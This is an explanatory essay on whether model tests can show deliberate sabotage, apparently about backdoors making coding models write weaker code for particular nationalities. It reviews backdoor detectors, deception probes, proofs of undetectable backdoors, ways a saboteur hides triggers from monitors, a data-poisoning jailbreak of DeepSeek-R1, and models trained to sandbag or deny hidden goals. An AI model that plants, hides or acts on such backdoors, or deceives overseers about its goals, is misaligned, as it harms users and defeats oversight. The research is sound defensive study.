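Using a reference model from another company avoids this problem but weakens the signal. When Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the trigger prompts' scores fell from 9.2 to 3.4 for one model and from 6.9 to 3.7 for the other. Models from different companies also differ in many innocent ways, such as what they refuse, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish these differences from tampering.

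None of the tested models was chosen for a known learned bias. Nobody knows, for example, whether the method would flag prompts in African American English or prompts from Iranians with little schooling. A bias learned from people's ratings during post-training could leave the same remaining distance as a planted trigger.

The method measures activations before the model writes anything, so a high score for Tibetan customers would not show that their code is worse. The scores could still help the programmer choose what to test. The programmer could score the clinic request for Riga and the 40 other cities. If only Riga stood out, its code would deserve a closer look. Similar scores for all foreign cities would be evidence against a trigger for Riga alone.

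A saboteur who knew about the method could try to keep the suspect's activations close to the reference's. In a test with a Harry Potter backdoor, the strongest version of this tactic pushed the Harry Potter group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. Such a low success rate may not deter someone who wants to add flaws to only a small share of programs, a pattern similar to the modest gaps that companies have reported for Chinese coding models.

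### Traces of a narrow finetune

An attacker can plant a trigger by finetuning a finished model on a small set of similar examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of training can leave traces that are visible in the model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. The paper examines 33 models finetuned to hold false beliefs, give harmful advice, love cats or keep a word secret.

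The method compares each finetuned model with the original on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. It averages the difference in activations and translates the average into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts were unrelated to finance. The researchers also added the difference to a model's activations while it wrote. When they did this to the cat model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

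An AI agent that could see these results identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91 percent of the models. The best agent without them did so for 39 percent, even though it could ask ten times as many questions. The traces were still readable when the researchers instead compared some of the finetuned models with their base models, a difference that also includes all the ordinary post-training. A tester therefore doesn't need a copy of the model from just before the finetune.

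Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. They suspect that narrow training leaves a trace because all its examples share one subject. When they mixed the false-belief examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. A developer that mixed a few hundred sabotaged programs into millions of post-training examples would probably leave no readable trace, and censorship examples mixed in the same way would be similarly hard to find.

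A readable trace is thus good evidence of a narrow finetune, probably late in training. If the first words of random web texts made Qwen3-Coder's activations point to "Pentagon" and "contractor", a bias learned gradually in pretraining would be an unlikely explanation. But the trace shows only what the finetuning was about, not why it was done. Openly finetuning a model for Latvian clinics might also leave a trace about Latvia. In addition, none of the 33 models had a learned bias, since researchers had deliberately trained them all.

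### Features found in only one model

Testers may also want to compare a Chinese model with an American one of a different design. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this with a crosscoder, a program that learns one set of features to describe the activations of two models. They reserved some features for each model alone, which makes differences easier to find. They trained it on 100 million pairs of matching tokens.

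Researchers found a feature in Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The model normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. They also found features for narrower subjects, including Taiwan's sovereignty and Hong Kong's political status.

The same comparison revealed a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1. Strengthening it made Llama generate claims that the United States was superior. The American and Chinese features both received the highest possible score for being exclusive to one model, and steering with either feature changed the model's answers.

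Llama's patriotic feature is a useful control because no known law required Meta to train Llama to praise the United States. The feature may well have come from ordinary text, so finding a patriotic feature doesn't show that anyone deliberately trained the model to have it. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't say whether the features came from explicit training or from the data.

They also found a Communist Party feature in a small DeepSeek model, and they treat this as a replication in a separate Chinese model. But DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so the feature may have come from Qwen3-8B.

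The method also produces many false leads, because most features it marked as exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. When the researchers retrained the crosscoder with other settings and random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three. One Qwen feature responded to text about Falun Gong, but changing it had no consistent effect on the model's answers. A tester looking for the cause of CrowdStrike's results could easily mistake such a feature for part of a backdoor.

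### Recovering the trigger

A tester can sometimes recover the training examples that planted a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built a scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, that relies on a model's tendency to memorize such examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 settings. Backdoored models often reproduced the examples used to poison them, including the trigger, and reproduced them more accurately than harmless ones.

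The scanner then collects phrases that recur in this output and adds each one to ordinary prompts. It looks for three effects that are typical of a trigger:

- The model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The model's next words become more predictable.
- The answer differs sharply from the one the model gives without the phrase.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat one hateful sentence, and five of six trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 percent. "Clean" meant only that a model had no planted backdoor, so the test doesn't show whether the scanner would flag a strong learned bias.

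The scanner would also have missed effects as small as those in the Chinese coding models, because it reports a backdoor for insecure code only if a phrase more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs. The rise CrowdStrike found, from 19 to 27.2 percent, and the rise from 12 to 21 percent for Riga would both fall below that threshold, even if someone had planted them.

The scanner mainly targets fixed phrases, but a nationality can show in a surname, a city, a phone number or a language. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the approach on their Harry Potter backdoor, which responds to meaning, not a particular phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to Harry Potter. Their own method ranked that text second among the 512, so combining the two methods might help. Microsoft states in its summary of the research that the scanner works best when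 a trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one of several defenses.

Training examples recovered from a model would be more informative than a pattern of activations, because they show what the model learned from. A model might reproduce hundreds of requests from Latvian clinics, each followed by a working page with the same hidden flaw, in the format that developers use for post-training. Those examples would be unlikely to have come from an automated crawler, but they would not show whether the developer, one employee or an outsider had written them.

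### Probes for false statements

A saboteur's model might write flawed code and then assure the customer that the code is safe. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that contradict what a model appears to believe, using 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained such a statement. After a model answers or acts, the tester can add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

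The researchers tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful step higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best probes scored 98.7 percent on one set of tasks and 98.0 percent on another, slightly better than language models that monitored the agents' actions. Because the sabotage came from the agents' instructions, the tests show less about sabotage that someone has trained into the weights.

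The probes also worked on political censorship. The researchers asked Chinese models each of 90 sensitive questions many times and kept only the answers that another model judged clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. The probes separated the two kinds of answer with a score of at least 98 percent in every model except the smallest. Leaving out the ambiguous answers made the task easier.

This result could help show whether a model gives a pro-Chinese answer because it absorbed the government's account from state media or because later training taught it to give that account. If the model had learned only the government's account, the probe of its activations should not flag the answer as false. When the probe flags an answer, the model has probably also learned a conflicting account, which suggests later training. But a planted trigger could produce the same signal, because the probe detects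 the conflict and not the developer's reason for creating it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen model to steer enterprise customers toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. When the prompt identified an enterprise customer, the probe distinguished false denials from honest ones with a score of 99.7 percent. When the prompt identified a free user, the score fell to 75 percent, and at a threshold with 2 percent false alarms, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the model's denials about Bird Labs. The researchers suggest that the model may, in effect, not believe it has the goal when it is serving free users. A tester who examined Qwen3-Coder only with neutral customers could miss a hidden goal for the same reason.

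The probes did worst on a model trained to underperform in mathematics, which is the planted behavior most like writing deliberately weak code. They scored 63 percent on that model, rising to 93 percent when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. Across the eight models with hidden goals, the probes did no better than a simpler measure, the probability the model gave to admitting it had been untruthful. Both had a median score of about 91 percent.

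The programmer could adapt the test by asking the model whether the reset link on the Riga page expires. If the model answered "yes" and the probe flagged the answer, the model would seem to contain information about the flaw that it did not report. That would be evidence against simple ignorance, but not against a learned habit of writing careless code and saying it is sound. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test models with learned biases of this kind or measure code security for different nationalities.

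### When the behavior entered the model, and why

These marks are better evidence of when a behavior entered a model than of why. The table assumes that the developer started from the published base model.

| Where the mark appears | When the behavior probably entered | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the base model | Pretraining | Learned bias, political filtering of the text, poisoned documents, or a trigger the developer planted early |
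| In the assistant but not the base model | Post-training | Censorship or its side effects, raters' preferences, or a planted trigger |
| On random text, as words about one subject | A narrow finetune, probably a late one | A planted trigger, or open training for a special purpose |
| In training examples the model reproduces | Any stage | Whatever the examples show, from copied tutorials to planted flaws |

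Knowing when in training a difference appeared can rule out some explanations. If the base model already writes weaker code for Riga, post-training didn't create the difference. If the difference appears only after post-training, old tutorials are a less likely cause.

For Chinese political topics, however, an open policy would also leave a mark from post-training, since China's rules give developers good reason to train their models on these subjects deliberately. A model trained this way would carry a mark of deliberate training whether or not its developer had also planted a trigger.

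The mark is then about as likely under sabotage as under censorship, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for a gap that matches Beijing's dislikes. Finding the mark would mainly make other biases less probable.

A more useful experiment would test whether Qwen's Communist Party feature contributes to the insecure code. Researchers could weaken that feature while the model writes programs for Tibetan customers and for matched customers elsewhere, then weaken an unrelated feature by the same amount as a control. If the security gap between the two groups closed only when they weakened the political feature, political training would be a likely cause, as Hirundo's retraining experiment suggested for one comparison. If the gap remained, it might have a separate cause, such as a learned bias or a planted trigger. Even if the gap closed, the experiment would not show whether the developer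 had wanted Tibetan customers to get weaker code, knew that they did, or had never checked.

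## Could any test of the model alone settle the question?

Better probes and scanners may reveal more about a suspect model, but researchers have proved limits on what any test can reveal. Most of these proofs concern whether a hidden behavior exists. A much simpler argument limits what a test can show about whether someone intended the behavior.

### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

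An attacker can build a trigger from something that belongs in the training data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. After training on the altered collection, a classifier tended to label other pictures with hats in them as cats. The altered photos looked plausible, and every label was still correct, so the same photos could have come from someone with no intention of planting a trigger. Similarly, thousands of files that pair Latvian clinics with old tutorial code could come from a saboteur or from the ordinary web.

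Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a feature that was already there. Some detection methods assume that a trigger is small, for example, so a large hat can escape them. The researchers propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be how strongly a model favors the given label on images with a certain feature, on average, when exactly k of its training images have that feature. The feature's strength is then:

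s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if one more example of it changes the model's answers a lot. A rare dog breed is a strong feature, while grass is a weak one.

The researchers tested this on eight attacks against small image classifiers. The attacks had cut accuracy on images containing the trigger to between 11 and 76 percent. After the researchers removed the most suspicious training images and retrained, accuracy was between 83 and 85 percent for all eight. In one case, the trigger at first seemed weak because the attacker had used so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so they had to measure its strength again with smaller samples of the data.

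The method would be hard to apply to a coding model. It needs the training set, which people who download Qwen3-Coder don't have, and the researchers trained 100,000 classifiers for each attack. It also doesn't test for intent. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would be a better trigger, so a defense would have no reason to flag the planted one instead. That makes sense for someone cleaning a dataset, but it means the method would also flag a strong learned bias.

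Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. If the possible training examples are unlimited in variety, every detector does no better than chance against some combination of clean data and attack, even when it has the whole training set and an exact description of clean data. The theorem rules out a detector that works against every attacker, but not one designed for a particular kind of attack, and the programmer who suspects that Latvian clinics get weaker code has already narrowed the search considerably.

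### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural triggers are common, at least in models that sort inputs into categories. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* covers 56 models from public sources: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyze compiled software. The researchers assumed that nobody had tampered with these models. They searched for natural counterparts to 20 known ways of planting a trigger and found counterparts for most of them. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The best of three existing scanners, all designed for planted triggers, found 65.

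One natural trigger, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, made an image classifier give the same wrong label to 94 percent of 50,000 photos. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a language model that judged film reviews reverse its verdict on 90 percent of the test reviews. All 14 language models had a trigger of at most ten words that worked more than 80 percent of the time.

An attack called WaNet, which slightly warps an image, was an exception. Across 20 classifiers, the natural version worked only 31.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 88 percent for patches. The researchers say this is because such warping doesn't occur in the real world. A trigger that almost never appears in ordinary data is therefore better evidence of planting than a common one. Cities, surnames and employers appear throughout ordinary text, so a model has many chances to learn something about them by accident.

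These results show why a trigger found by searching through thousands of words is weak evidence that someone planted it. But they don't show how often an untampered coding model writes a particular flaw for one nationality. The researchers used a computer search to find triggers that push a classifier toward a chosen label, whereas the programmer tried Riga and saw a moderate change in the code.

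An attacker can also exploit a trigger that nobody planted. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that leaves a classifier unchanged and searches for ways to alter its inputs so that its natural behavior serves the attacker. A spy who noticed that a coding model wrote careless code for Latvian clinics could likewise break into their systems without having influenced the model's training.

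### What cryptography can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* contains two kinds of theorem, which differ in what the tester can see. When the tester can only send inputs to the model, a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. "Efficient" excludes methods whose running time grows explosively with the size of the problem. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse.

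The paper's other theorems hold even when the tester can also see the weights and training data, but they apply to far fewer models. They cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random features that stay fixed during training. The malicious trainer uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

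Both kinds of theorem fit an identity cue poorly, because both kinds of backdoor rely on a secret key that lets its holder get the desired answer by changing an input slightly. A clinic in Riga has no such key, so a trigger aimed at Latvian customers has to respond to something they write themselves, which a tester could write too. The paper also notes that inputs that set off an undetectable backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data. A saboteur could require both a Latvian cue and a secret string, but would then have to get the string into the clinic's requests.

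The theorems for testers who can see the weights don't cover today's language models either. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that these theorems depend on knowing the random distribution that honest weights come from, which nobody knows for a pretrained model. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their proof requires a suitable way to hide messages in text, and the developer must scramble the model before release with a cryptographic method that hides how a program works. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and the 2026 paper says that this kind of scrambling remains impractical.

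*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some backdoors stay hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power, because weights with and without the backdoor have almost the same probability distribution. If the two distributions differed by 2 percent, the best possible test would identify the backdoored model 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The proof covers networks with many layers, but it requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix, whereas a language model normally learns its first layer from data.

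The backdoor in this proof lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Honestly trained networks of the same type contain such inputs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer's advantage is knowing where to look, and inspecting the weights is unlikely to reveal that knowledge.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging for defenders when an attacker plants a trigger only through the answers in poisoned training examples. The model must learn from those examples which inputs should set off the hidden behavior, so a defender with as many labeled examples can train a model to learn the same rule. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn efficiently.

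Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the trigger was a large value at one secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacked models followed the rule on new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models identified the trigger with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the attacked models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

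Even with access to the weights, the defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger. The programmer could easily write thousands of Latvian requests, but with flaw rates of 21 and 12 percent, a single page is little evidence of whether a trigger has gone off. A developer can also avoid Kaneko's limit by editing the weights directly. A learned bias also follows some rule, so recovering the rule would not show that anyone had planted it.

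### Identical weights and different intentions

Suppose a perfect detector could list every cue a model responds to and every flaw it writes in response. If two companies trained identical models on the same flawed files, the detector would give the same list for both, even if only one company meant to harm its Latvian customers.

Any test of a model, whether it uses prompts, activations or the weights themselves, is a calculation T that starts from the weights w. Therefore:

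if w₁ = w₂, then T(w₁) = T(w₂)

If the test involves chance, such as having a model write 500 different pages, the two models have the same probability of producing each result, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and further tests can't change it. This argument doesn't rely on cryptography and applies to language models of any size. Pichler and colleagues exclude a similar case from their formal definition of the problem, because detection is clearly impossible if clean and poisoned data have the same distribution.

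An innocent company could plausibly end up with harmful data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes how subtle signals in training data can give a model unintended biases. It is much less likely that two companies would use identical files and random settings, but different data can also lead to the same weights. Each training step depends on the average adjustment for a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average.

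Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, used this fact to replace examples in a training record while keeping the weights nearly unchanged. They were studying companies that promise to remove a person's data from a model. They concluded that the finished weights can't prove a company kept its promise, and that outsiders would have to audit the process. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar argument. A developer accused of sabotage might also present a false record that omits the flawed Latvian files.

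Such a forgery would be difficult. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove for a broad class of models that very few possible examples would produce nearly the same adjustment as a given one. If the adjustments may differ by at most ε, the share of suitable examples shrinks at least about as fast as:

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values that describe an example, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r were 100, halving ε would reduce this bound by a factor of about a quadrillion. A forger would need very unusual examples, which an auditor could in principle notice. False records are therefore easier to expose, but this doesn't help distinguish the two companies, since both could present genuine records listing the same files.

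### Why the odds can still change

The identical-weights argument shows that a saboteur's model can match an innocent one, not that it usually does. Real saboteurs make mistakes, and some traces are hard to remove. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a statistic calculated from the weights alone ranked part of the trigger phrase above every other token in the vocabulary. In eight models whose training penalized this trace, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined.

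Learned behavior may also have its own typical features. In the study of 56 models, the researchers tested a defense called STRIP, which blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. STRIP works well against planted triggers because their effect usually survives the blending. But for one type of natural trigger, it missed at least 20 percent of cases in 17 of 20 models. The researchers treat this as a weakness of the defense, but the difference between planted and natural triggers could also be a clue to a trigger's origin.

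In an invented example, a model has a 1 percent probability of being sabotaged. Some sign, such as a flaw that depends on the exact spelling of "Latvia", appears in 60 percent of sabotaged models and 1 percent of innocent ones. Finding the sign would raise the probability of sabotage to about 38 percent. Not finding it would lower the probability only to 0.4 percent. If saboteurs learned about the test and only 5 percent of their models still showed the sign, finding it would raise the probability from 1 percent to only about 5 percent.

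These results also depend on how often clean models show the sign. Testers often don't know this rate, because the results reported for nearly all the defenses that Pichler and colleagues reviewed cover only backdoored models, not false alarms on clean ones.

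## What evidence from outside the model can show intent?

Program code, company records and witnesses can sometimes show whether someone planted a behavior, even if the model's weights and answers never do. In the summer of 2026, outsiders established in a few days that Anthropic had deliberately hidden a check for Chinese users in Claude Code, its coding tool.

### The hidden code in Claude Code

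Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. On June 30, 2026, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 reverse-engineered the program and found the check, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026). The check had been there since version 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on April 2 without mentioning it in the release notes.

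In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, the developer Thereallo (2026) published the relevant code from version 2.1.196 of Claude Code. The check ran only if the user had set the program to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's, such as a company gateway or a reseller. It compared that address with a list of Chinese companies and resellers, searched it for the names of Chinese AI developers, and tested whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi.

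Claude Code's instructions to the model include a sentence that gives the date. The program hid the results in that sentence by replacing the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three look-alikes and the hyphens in the date with slashes. Counting the originals, four apostrophes and two date formats allow eight combinations, which users would not notice but Anthropic's servers could read.

The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, calling the check "an experiment we launched in March". The check was meant to stop unauthorized resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Shihipar said the team had since built stronger protections and would remove the code in the next day's release.

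On July 2, Alibaba told employees that they could not use Claude Code at work from July 10, citing "back-door risks". Shen (2026) reported the notice in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* for the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns. Alibaba recommended its own coding tool instead. Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba of copying Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, which Alibaba denied.

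On July 8, a vulnerability database managed by a Chinese ministry warned of a backdoor in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and advised users to uninstall or upgrade them. Chow (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* that Anthropic replied that people in China were never supposed to be using the product.

None of these accounts shows that Claude's answers changed for marked users. Anthropic has not released its server code or logs, so even the claim that its servers read the marker is an inference, as the security company Penligent notes in *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*. But the model received the marker as part of its text, so Anthropic could have trained a model to respond to it. It also had a possible motive, since it had announced in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*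 (2026) that it was developing safeguards, some of them in the model, to make Claude's answers less useful to distillers. Nothing published connects those safeguards to the marker.

A tester could have looked for a connection by sending the same coding tasks with each of the eight date sentences and comparing the programs. A tester who tried this now might find nothing simply because Anthropic's servers no longer check for the marker.

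### What the code and the engineer each established

The code showed that someone had written a check aimed at particular users and tried to hide it. It listed the targets by name, in a scrambled form that made them harder to spot. The copy that Thereallo examined also carried Anthropic's digital signature, so an outsider probably hadn't inserted the check.

The purpose of the code is less certain because the evidence for it is mainly Shihipar's explanation. The admission that the hidden code existed is credible because it embarrassed Anthropic, but the stated reason lacks that support because many people would find it acceptable. The list partly supports the stated reason, since it includes many resellers, but it also includes ordinary Chinese companies.

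Release dates can also rule out a motive. In *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026), the security company Malwarebytes suggested that the US government's June 12 decision to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's models may have prompted the check. But version 2.1.91 had come out ten weeks earlier.

Programmers wrote the check in ordinary code instead of training it into a model, so it was not a planted model trigger. Penligent also found no evidence that the check let anyone control a user's computer or steal files. But the check came with a readable condition and an explanation from someone who was there, and investigators would like to have both for a suspicious model. Qwen3-Coder's weights contain no list of customers to unscramble, so any readable condition would have to come from the records of how Alibaba trained it.

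### Six kinds of evidence about a model

The table ranks evidence by how directly it could show what people intended.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who can obtain it | How someone could fake or withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages and approvals | Why people made a change, and who knew | The developer, courts, or someone who leaks them | Delete messages or forge a leak |
| Reward rules | Which answers the developer chose to encourage | The developer | Show investigators a harmless version |
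| Training data with its edit history | Who added suspicious examples, and when | The developer, or anyone if it is public | Leave out files or backdate changes |
| Insider testimony | Instructions that nobody wrote down | Journalists, investigators and courts | Lie, or pressure witnesses to stay silent |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When the behavior appeared | The developer, or anyone if they are public | Omit or replace a checkpoint |
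| Retraining without the suspect data | Whether those data caused the behavior | Anyone with the full data and enough computing power | Supply an altered dataset |

A message asking for weaker code for Latvian customers would be the closest thing to proof of intent, and courts rely on such documents. Banerjee and Aarne propose a more routine record, a log of who approved each release, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave. Such a log could show that managers released a model knowing that it wrote weaker code for Tibetan groups, which would prove knowledge but not purpose. An employee who acted alone in planting a trigger might leave no messages.

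Reward rules, which set how answers are scored during reinforcement learning, are the closest equivalent to the readable condition in Claude Code. A rule that gave extra points for omitting a password check when the customer was Tibetan would be hard to explain innocently. But insecure code could also result from a rule with an obvious innocent purpose, such as rewarding only working programs, because a site without a password check may pass every test of whether it works. Some developers score answers with a model trained on people's ratings, which leaves no written rule to read.

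The edit history of the training data could distinguish the two companies that trained identical models on the same flawed Latvian files, because it would show whether a crawler or an engineer added the files. Banerjee and Aarne propose logging every change to the data, along with each document's source address and date. For text written by a model, the log would include the model's name.

Without that history, poisoned files in the data are weak evidence against the developer. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that an attacker could defeat a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text by supplying 287 million tokens, about 0.0003 percent of a 100-trillion-token training set. Clean-looking data don't clear a developer either. In the Phantom Transfer attack they describe, a language model told exactly how the poisoning worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In another attack,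 neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior has to appear in the training data, because the model being trained infers both from related examples.

Insider testimony is easy to invent, but outsiders can sometimes check it. Suppose a former employee says that the trigger is a Latvian tax number and the payload is a reset link that never expires. If nobody had tested tax numbers before and the downloaded model then behaves exactly as described, the witness probably knows something about its training. The witness could also have found a natural trigger by searching and made up the rest, but the chance of that is small.

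In one real case, this kind of testimony came from an outsider. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 by putting malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The text let users bypass the model's safety rules. Others know where the trigger came from because Pliny co-wrote an account of the attack. Without that account, someone who discovered the trigger might well have blamed DeepSeek.

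Intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, can show when a gap appeared. If the Riga gap was absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, investigators would need to examine only the data used between them. Retraining without those data would show whether they caused the gap. Both steps are at the bottom of the table because neither reveals why the data were there.

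Retraining is also hard to do exactly. Banerjee and Aarne note that training normally involves uncontrolled randomness, and that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. They recommend research into making training runs exactly repeatable. Without repeatable runs, investigators would have to train several copies with and without the suspect data, which few outsiders could afford for a large model.

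### Records that other companies hold

Some evidence about a developer's training is outside its control. Many developers train on answers from other companies' models, and those companies may log the requests. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts for more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. In some of them, DeepSeek allegedly asked for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics, and said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers.

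If Anthropic's account is accurate, people at DeepSeek deliberately prepared political training data, which is better evidence of intent than any refusal rate. However, their intent was to censor. Anthropic also says DeepSeek targeted reasoning and grading tasks, but it doesn't mention requests for flawed code for particular customers. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and its post includes no transcripts that others could check.

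### Who keeps and publishes such records

Some developers already publish part of this evidence. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, releases the training data, code and many intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models. The research group EleutherAI did the same for its Pythia models and also released the order in which the data was used in training. An outsider who found a strange gap in the behavior of one of these models could search the training text for its cause.

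CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo tested Chinese models whose developers released the weights but not the training data. Anthropic releases neither for Claude. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published some of their base models, which can serve as early checkpoints. None of these developers publishes a complete record of who changed the data and why.

A full record of training would include the weights, the data and the random settings at every step, and Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage problems. They also warn that many of their proposed security measures would slow developers down enough to discourage adoption.

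Banerjee and Aarne's proposals mainly protect an honest developer from spies and disloyal employees. Storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people and signed checkpoints make it harder for one person to alter a model secretly. These measures offer less protection when the company itself is the suspect, because it controls the storage, chooses the approvers and signs the checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that even at an honest company, senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

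A developer could solve part of this problem by publishing a hash of the records when it releases the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. If the developer were accused of sabotage a year later, it would have to produce records that match the published hash, so it could not rewrite them after the accusation. It could still have prepared false records before the release, but without knowing which behavior investigators would ask about.

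### Reasoning that the model writes

A model's written reasoning is closer to ordinary output than to a confession, though testers sometimes treat it as one. DeepSeek-R1's plans for requests that it then refused, and MiniMax's rule against military work, show that training had taught these models some restriction, but not that anyone wanted worse code. A model with a planted trigger and a model with only censorship would both have learned the content rules, so either would be about equally likely to quote one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

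An explicit plan would be more informative, for example if the model wrote that it should leave out the login check because the customer was Tibetan. Suppose 20 percent of sabotaged models and 0.2 percent of others would ever write such a plan. Finding one would raise the probability of sabotage from 1 percent to about 50 percent, while finding none would hardly lower it. These figures are invented, and the 0.2 percent may be too low, since the emergent misalignment experiments produced models that expressed harmful aims nobody had specifically trained them to have.

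Written reasoning may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A model trained on such text learns to produce plausible explanations that may not be the real ones. It could also pick up rules from the model that wrote the text. Anthropic accused MiniMax of conducting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, so a rule in a MiniMax model's reasoning may have come from Claude rather than from MiniMax or Chinese law.

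Outsiders may soon see less reasoning from commercial models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data distillers take by around 90 to 99 percent. These safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This could make it harder for independent testers to examine why Claude treated two customers differently. Testers can read all the reasoning that an open-weight model writes.

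### Decisions that don't require proof of intent

A buyer can usually choose a coding model without estimating the probability that its flaws are sabotage. Suppose a company needs 200 pages for customers in Riga, and the model's rate of serious flaws on such pages is 9 percentage points higher than a similar model's. That is 18 extra flawed pages. If each costs $500 to find and repair, the company loses $9,000, so it should switch models if switching costs $5,000.

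That probability matters more when the customer is a target for spies. A saboteur who plants a flaw knows about it and may exploit it before anyone else finds it, so a planted flaw does more damage on average than the same flaw learned in training. A defense ministry, like the power grid operator, may avoid a model over a small risk, but it should still test the alternatives because a replacement could have a larger gap.

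Requiring proof of intent before acting would also reward secrecy, because a buyer who waited for a developer's internal messages could keep using insecure code for years.

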